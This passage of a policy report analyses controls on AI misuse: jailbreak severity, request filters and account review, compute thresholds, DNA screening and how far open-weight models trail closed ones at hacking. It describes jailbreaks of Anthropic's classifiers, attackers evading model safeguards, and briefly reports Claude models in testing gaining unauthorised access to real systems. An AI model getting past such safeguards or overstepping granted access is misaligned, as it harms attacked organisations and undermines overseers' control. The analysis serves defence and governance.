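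Any enterprise customer can also use Mythos without belonging to either programme, through Claude Security, which runs on the model to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's abilities but can't direct it freely. A list of flaws in somebody else's code would still help an attacker, but an attacker could do much less with Claude Security than in a conversation with Mythos.

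Blocking a capability takes away the best model's lead over the next one, so the block is valuable only while that lead lasts. CAISI gave models known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scored how far each got towards a working attack. With the providers' outer safeguards switched off, the first Mythos model earned 57% of the available points, Opus 4.8 earned 38% and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. A blocked user of Fable therefore falls back to a model that is clearly weaker but still capable, and that has its own safeguards.

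The ability itself remains in the weights, so anyone who stole them would get the model without Fable's classifiers. Testing for dangerous capabilities can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet. UK AISI reported a similar incident with Mythos 5, after deliberately giving the model internet access.

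### When is a safeguard broken?

The dispute of June 2026 was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model should be taken off the market. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets answers that were blocked as a safety margin but were probably harmless. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

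Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the minor category. In one case, though, the researchers had obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, and all eight produced the same demonstration. This supports Anthropic's claim that the leak did not make the world more dangerous. But Fable's classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing, so the safeguard did fail in that case. The government could reasonably worry about a failure in a new safeguard even when the first output to get through was harmless.

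Developers and governments had no common scale for such arguments, so Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the rating is zero whatever the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have rated as serious, but one that produced the same output today would rate zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

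This is a sensible way to rank repairs, but it has two problems as a standard for governments. Anthropic wrote the scale just after an incident that scores very low on it. The scale also counts other AI models as existing tools, so a jailbreak becomes less severe on it whenever somebody releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the attack does as much damage as before. California's Act uses a stricter baseline. It disregards information only if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model.

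Nobody has built a model that cannot be jailbroken. UK AISI tested more than 30 leading systems over two years and found vulnerabilities in every system's safeguards. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued in June that a rule against narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases from leading developers. The company is right about this, because every current model would fail to meet such a rule.

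Developers can make jailbreaks much harder, though. UK AISI found that breaking the safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

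A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out that a determined team could find one. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random at a constant rate, averaging one every 334 hours, there is still a 5% chance that they find none in a thousand hours (e^(−1000/334) ≈ 0.05). Ten people working full-time get through 334 hours in less than a week. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers may be less skilled than the testers or better motivated. In an earlier public trial, in February 2025, Anthropic invited people to attack a demonstration of its classifiers, and one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

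An attainable standard would therefore cover how much effort a jailbreak takes and how quickly the developer responds. It could require a developer to show that independent experts need at least a certain number of hours to find a universal jailbreak, that monitoring would probably detect the attempts, and that the developer can fix a serious gap in its safeguards within days. Anthropic's response to the Amazon technique would meet the last requirement, since within about two weeks it had a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Such a standard only makes sense for a hosted model, because a developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

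### Reading code and fixing its flaws

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers ask for this every day. But the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use a description of the flaw to know where to look. Even with only the repaired code, an attacker can compare it with the original and work out what was wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes build attacks from public patches this way.

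Criminal law on hacking already treats identical actions differently depending on whether the system's owner gave permission. A model provider can make the same distinction if it can verify the permission, which the verification programmes try to do. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in *Foreign Policy in Focus*, therefore goes too far in concluding that there is no real difference between offensive and defensive use, and that no law can draw a distinction that doesn't exist in the technology.

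The work also divides into steps, some of which attackers need much more than defenders do. Both have to find flaws, but a defender can usually repair one without writing a full attack. Security testers do write attacks to show that a flaw matters, but hardly any defender needs working ransomware. Anthropic's classes are strictest for the steps that help attackers most.

Finding flaws is the hardest capability to restrict, and Anthropic has changed its rule for it. At first it tried to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. That rule is difficult to apply, since the provider has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. With Fable 5.1, the company allowed everyone to search source code for flaws but continued to block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable files that users install. This roughly separates a company's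 programmers, who have its source code, from outsiders, who often have only the compiled program. It fails for open-source software, where everybody has the source, and it blocks honest researchers who examine commercial products without the maker's help.

Anthropic defends the change by citing the security community's long experience that publishing flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. That experience comes from a time when people found flaws slowly enough for maintainers to keep up. When Anthropic announced the potential flaws that the first Mythos model had found, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so the argument now depends on how fast maintainers can fix what the models find.

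### Why biology is different

Biology has the same overlap between good and harmful uses, but the overlap affects fewer people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the request may not be able to distinguish such work from an attempt to make a weapon.

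Most people who ask about biology want something harmless, such as an explanation of a blood test. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained it. Biology questions were then redirected to a weaker model about 85% less often, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still redirected. No comparable change is available for cybersecurity, because secure programming is part of every programmer's job.

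The remaining block makes Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development. But the affected researchers mostly work for universities and companies that a provider can verify, and allowing a dangerous request could do far more harm than blocking a legitimate one. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, while software companies can patch a flaw in days. Accepting more false alarms in biology than in cybersecurity is therefore reasonable, provided that researchers can get approval quickly and wherever they work. In September, however, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

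These choices bind only the providers that make them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

### Controls outside the model

Biology also offers a later point of control, because someone who wants to build a virus from a design usually has to order synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can check the order and the customer. They compare the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose if they find a match. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do this. The group estimates that its members make up about 80% of the market.

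Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any, but it is far from reliable. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. AI design tools can also alter a dangerous protein's sequence so much that it no longer resembles the entry in the database. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) generated tens of thousands of such variants on a computer and found that screening software missed many of them. After the software makers updated their products, the new versions caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

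American rules on DNA screening have mostly relied on funding conditions. A White House framework of April 2024 told recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, and planned to lower the minimum length of sequence that companies must check from 200 DNA letters to 50 by October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The original framework put no duty on a company that sold only to private customers. Separate rules forbid unregistered possession of genetic material that can produce listed viruses, but they punish the buyer and don't require the seller to screen orders. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

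Specialised biological models need controls of their own. They are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and many are small, free to download and made by universities. In 2025 Epoch AI surveyed 375 of them and found that only 3% had any safeguards. One exception is Evo 2, an open-weight model that designs and analyses DNA. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that further training restored some of the missing ability, though the model's performance was still weak.

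A developer could instead host such a model and give only verified researchers access, but the law does little to encourage this. The US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is twenty times the old biological threshold but only a fiftieth of the amount at which California's Act begins to apply.

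## Which control follows misuse risk most closely?

Controls on accounts and requests follow misuse risk most closely because they are based on what someone is doing with a model. They work only on hosted models, though, and attackers also use open-weight ones. Chip limits, model-size thresholds and nationality bans are based on facts that have much less to do with harm.

### Two measures of fit

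A control tracks misuse well if it catches a large share of dangerous uses (high *recall*) and a large share of what it catches is dangerous (high *precision*).

A control needs both reasonably good precision and reasonably good recall, because either is easy to achieve alone. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, recall was perfect because the shutdown stopped every dangerous use of that model, but precision was no better than if the company had picked users at random. A filter that blocked only people who said they were criminals would have excellent precision but miss almost all misuse.

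The table gives rough judgements for misuse by criminals and hackers. Nobody has measured either share for a whole layer.

| Layer | Control | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Limits on chip exports | Very low, since criminals need few chips | Low, since most buyers run ordinary businesses |
| Weights | Export licences | Low, since little misuse needs unpublished weights | Low, since most recipients are ordinary customers |
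| Weights | Security against theft | Low, since few attackers steal weights | Very high |
| Access | Bans by nationality | Uncertain, since attackers can lie | Very low |
| Access | Account monitoring | Moderate on hosted models, none on open ones | High once a person has reviewed the case |
| Capabilities | Request filters | Often high on hosted models, none on open ones | Low before any review |

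Security against theft is the most precise control because almost everyone who breaks into an AI company has bad intentions. Chip limits would rate much better if the aim were to hold back a rival state.

### Training compute as a sign of danger

Several laws single out models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the case for this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. A developer that uses less compute to avoid a rule will normally end up with a weaker model. More compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing power, so a threshold at that level exempts universities and most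 start-ups.

Compute is only indirectly connected to risk. More compute reduces a model's loss (its error in predicting text), a lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. If, for illustration, each of these three links had a correlation of magnitude 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51^2 ≈ 0.26).

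Heim and Koessler themselves called training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They wanted regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine, and to base the required safeguards on tests of what a model can do. Hooker (2024) was more sceptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected fixed thresholds to fail.

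Developments since then have mostly weakened the link. Training has become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out, needed about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 about two years later.

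Developers are also training more large models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators would have more models to examine and would still miss small, efficient ones that can do what the largest models did a few years earlier.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run with little additional compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match the effect of using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

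Users can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the main compute thresholds don't account for this. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one go might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts.

Hacking suits repeated attempts, because an attack either works or doesn't. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed a simulated network intrusion once in ten attempts, would succeed at least once in 22 attempts with a probability of

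1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90,

if each attempt had a one-in-ten chance and the attempts were independent. One success in ten is thin evidence for that rate, and the owner of a real network might notice the failures.

Software built around a model, called a "scaffold", also improves its performance by letting it use tools and split up a task. UK AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40%.

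In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a threshold on the compute used to run a model would depend on how each person uses the model, which is much harder to regulate. He adds that the problem is limited because the gains from more compute level off. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more compute might not be able to make good use of most of it.

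Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models. Training Evo 2, a DNA model, took only about a fifth of the compute set by the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler meant their compute filter for general-purpose models and left specialised ones to other rules.

Despite these problems, lawmakers still use both numbers:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
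| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025 |
| China's draft export catalogue | 10^26, as one of three tests | Draft |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export control on weights (4E091) | 10^26 | Removed in November 2026 |

How precise a threshold needs to be depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as systemic risks. This approach is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. If a harmless model is included, its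 developer has to do some testing and paperwork.

The same compute threshold is harder to defend in an export rule, where crossing it triggers a licence requirement whether or not the model is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argued that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The American and Chinese export rules used compute for roughly that purpose.

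A crude threshold has practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that simple proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but recommends that any threshold in law be easy to change. These advantages don't help much with misuse by users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that thresholds set out what developers should do as models improve but barely address who may obtain the resulting abilities.

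### How attackers got their models

In most serious cases of misuse so far, attackers have not needed the largest models, which suggests that model size is a poor guide to misuse.

A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming tool, for a spying campaign in 2025, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each attack. The group needed no advanced chips of its own and no copy of the model's weights. It got past both Anthropic's ban on users in China and the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's investigators then found the operation and closed the accounts.

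Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the study recorded 13,873 actions by these accounts, and that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks. The average was about 17 actions per account, so an investigator reviewing a whole account usually had much more evidence than a filter judging a single request.

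A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including spying on dissidents, propaganda and a network of fake dating apps. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target American naval forces. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos.

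Fable's stricter safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the evidence is weak. Fable was on general sale for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new. The report does show that people can do serious harm without the most capable model.

By November 2026 attackers were also using models in ways that developers could hardly see. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for authorised security testing that let a model look for and exploit weaknesses by itself. They ran these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC said the framework getting the most attention was Artex, and the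 FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes one attack in more detail, citing Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without telling it how to look. Within 90 minutes, the model found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries. Loui said many groups get by with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

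These reports show three main routes to misuse: an ordinary hosted account, resold access to a hosted model, and an open model. They don't show which is most common. Anthropic can report only on misuse of its own models, and the victim of an attack can often see the intrusion but not which model the attacker used.

The route an attacker takes to a model determines who can intervene. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that companies providing access are often best placed to stop misuse, since they can see how customers open accounts, pay, hide their location and use the model. The record supports this for hosted accounts and, to a lesser degree, for resold ones, where the host sees the reseller's traffic but not the customers. It doesn't hold when attackers run an open model on their own machines, because there is no host. Export limits on chips would have done little to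 stop misuse through any of the three routes.

### A filter for 100 million users

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose that 100 million people use a hosted model and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags

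0.95 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 950 + 99,999 = 100,949 people.

Only 950 of the flagged users are malicious, a precision of 0.94%. The filter is still very informative, because about one in 106 flagged users is malicious, compared with one in 100,000 users overall. But for half of the flagged users to be malicious, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 105,000.

Real filters may interrupt far more legitimate work than this. Fable 5's classifiers originally affected up to one session in twenty, though the share of users affected could be different.

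Suppose the government bans foreigners instead. Say that 80 million of the users are foreign and that they include 950 of the 1,000 malicious users, an assumption that favors the ban. If nobody lies about their nationality, the ban has the same recall as the filter. But it shuts out 80 million people, almost 800 times as many as the filter flags, and only about one in 84,000 of them is malicious, which is hardly better than choosing users at random.

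The ban would do worse in practice, because attackers have more reason than honest users to get false papers. If half of the malicious foreigners got them, the ban would stop 475 attackers and still exclude nearly 80 million people. Blocked attackers could also switch to another company's model. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* points out that the June 2026 order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

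A filter's results improve much more when the host reviews them. Suppose an automated check of each flagged account's history clears 99% of the honest users and keeps 90% of the malicious ones flagged. Staff then review the remaining accounts, clearing 95% of the honest users and keeping 95% of the malicious ones flagged.

| Stage | Malicious users | Honest users | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
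| Nationality ban, nobody lies | 950 | 79,999,050 | 0.001% | 95% |
| Filter alone | 950 | 99,999 | 0.94% | 95% |
| Filter and history check | 855 | 1,000 | 46% | 86% |
| Filter, history check and staff | 812 | 50 | 94% | 81% |

At half an hour per account, staff would need about 930 hours for the last stage. Examining everyone the filter flagged would take about 50,000 hours, or 28 people working for a year. The extra precision also means missing 138 of the malicious users whom the filter caught.

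The calculation assumes that each check's mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic. A professional who breaks into clients' networks to test them will have requests and an account history that both look like an attacker's. Verification programmes exist partly for such people.

Review also takes time, and an attacker may need only 90 minutes. A host can deal with this by responding in stages. It can pass a flagged request to a weaker model at once, which barely inconveniences an honest user, and close the account only after somebody has reviewed it. A nationality ban can't be staged this way, because it blocks users for being foreign and there is no suspicious behaviour to review.

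### Can a control see the context?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that trying to build a model that people can't misuse is mistaken from the start. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology.

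If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better engineering cannot make a filter accurate when it sees only the request. For example, if 1,000 network administrators and one attacker send exactly the same words, the filter must either let the attacker through or block all 1,001 people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

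The argument is much stronger against request filters than against account controls. A host can examine hundreds of requests together, check who the customer is and compare the account's activity with a real attack. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and think identifying malicious users afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. The espionage case fits their view, since the individual requests passed as security testing but the investigation of accounts exposed the group.

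Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This position is more convincing because context matters more for some requests than for others. Honest people often ask for marketing emails but rarely for ransomware, so a ransomware filter can have good precision without any information about the user.

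One of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting judgements has not held up well. In 2024 they thought open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding. The NCSC now names cheap open models as one reason attackers can work so quickly and persistently at low cost. But it also says that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, as does Rescorla's (2026) conclusion that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical.

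Unlike controls on AI, defences at the target work whether the intruder used a hosted model, an open one or none. An alarm on a company's network responds to the break-in itself, so nobody has to guess anyone's intentions. The NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. But these defences put the burden on the people under attack. The healthcare organisation in Argentina would have had to find and fix its own flaw before a stranger's model found it.

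## How far do open-weight models undo the controls?

Open-weight models undo controls on access and capabilities after a delay. In government tests published in July 2026, the leading open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Controls on chips hold up better because training a leading model still takes a lot of computing power, though running one takes only about sixteen chips.

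Controls on closed models restrict access only to capabilities that the best open model lacks, and only until an open model catches up. Most AI policy assumes that a few companies run the powerful models and that governments can intervene through those companies, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes in *Import AI 465*, but open-weight models like Kimi K3 break that assumption.

### Counting the months

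The gap between open and closed models is usually expressed as a delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

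Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and one from 2024, cited in *Beyond the Binary*, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. These estimates exclude models that developers haven't released. That omission matters little for criminals, who can't use those models, but it matters a great deal for rivalry between states.

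An open-weight model that lags only slightly on a general index may lag further at hacking. Many general tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. The open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 97.8% of the competition mathematics problems CAISI gave it, slightly more than the first Mythos model's 95.0%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored less than 40% of Mythos's points.

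Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Clark suspects Moonshot of doing so with Kimi K3. He works for a competitor, but CAISI found a similar discrepancy in GLM-5.2. Z.ai, which developed the model, placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which could not have leaked into the training data.

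An open-weight model can also lag closed models by less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI uses a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. By its estimates, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. It was six months behind in general ability but only four in hacking, so a regulator concerned about hacking has to test for it separately.

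### What the British and American testers found

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight would normally need someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

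For the second kind of test, UK AISI built simulated computer networks. The main one represents a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete a 32-step attack, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader at hacking even when it came out.

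Together these results give the lag of four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because the next step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. This matters because an attacker may be able to fix a model's poor planning with better software around it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

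The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. The table combines results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
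|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Running the attacker's own code in the browser's software | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

Running one's own code on the target is the most serious outcome, because it lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never did this in 41 tasks. If its chance of success had been more than about 7% on each task, it would probably have succeeded at least once (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). So the gap was wide at the hardest step. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench in this comparison and reached step 11 on average in the network.

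The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is enough to worry the owner of a small, badly defended network, but the simulation made the attack easier. UK AISI gave the model a foothold in the network and deliberately left a path through it. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an attacker can get from them. Anthropic's classifiers would interrupt a Fable user who asked for an exploit, while Kimi K3 would try to write it. Kimi K3 may therefore already be more useful to an attacker who can't get past the classifiers, even though it is the weaker model.

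### The gap since July

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October it was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best closed models scored 171.

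Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* translates this into a lag of six to seven months. That looks longer than the lag UK AISI found on its short tasks, partly because Barry counts up to October. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, GPT-5.4 was only about five months old. Some of the scores also come from just a few tests.

A model that is months behind can still do damage. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before the repaired version reaches users, and an attacker can study the repairs in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. In one case, the attacker could copy files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. An attacker would still have to get people to visit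 the page, and Firefox's developers can reduce the danger by shipping repairs sooner.

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking by removing hacking material from its training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still did better than its predecessor, as one would expect if much of the skill comes from general coding ability.

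Closed models have also improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, again with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger defences than the one Kimi K3 got through, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model in July, failed every attempt.

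The first Mythos model, which is closed, completed the older network attack in April 2026. Kimi K3, an open model, did so about three months later, in July, though much less reliably. If open models trail GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, they will be able to break into the harder network in the first half of 2027. UK AISI cautions against simple projections of this kind because open developers may not be able to reproduce the largest jumps.

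There is much less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too and refused none of the dual-use ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's biology test measured whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Neither result shows how much an open model would help someone in a laboratory.

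### What it takes to run Kimi K3

At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers commonly build servers with eight of them. One server holds 1.13 terabytes, which is too little. Two hold 2.26 terabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

Sixteen H200s have a total processing performance of about 253,000 (16 × 15,800), or 2% of the November chip rule's threshold of 12,000,000. Storing the parameters at four bits can make a model slightly less accurate, but many users accept that.

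At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip, renting the two servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A criminal group could afford this and run many attacks at once. Amateurs don't need to rent servers, because other companies host open models and charge by the request. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Even if Kimi K3 cost as much per attempt as Opus, ten attempts would cost $850, and on average one would succeed.

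Companies that host open models can monitor their customers and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. But a customer who loses an account can move to another host or run the model on rented servers. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes little difference, because the conditions TechInformed describes do not apply to internal use. They cover businesses that sell access to the model, and products with many users or high revenue.

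### Should governments restrict open models?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived a dispute in Washington over Chinese open models. Some officials wanted a de facto ban, and the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes another 2025 proposal, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" after another official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

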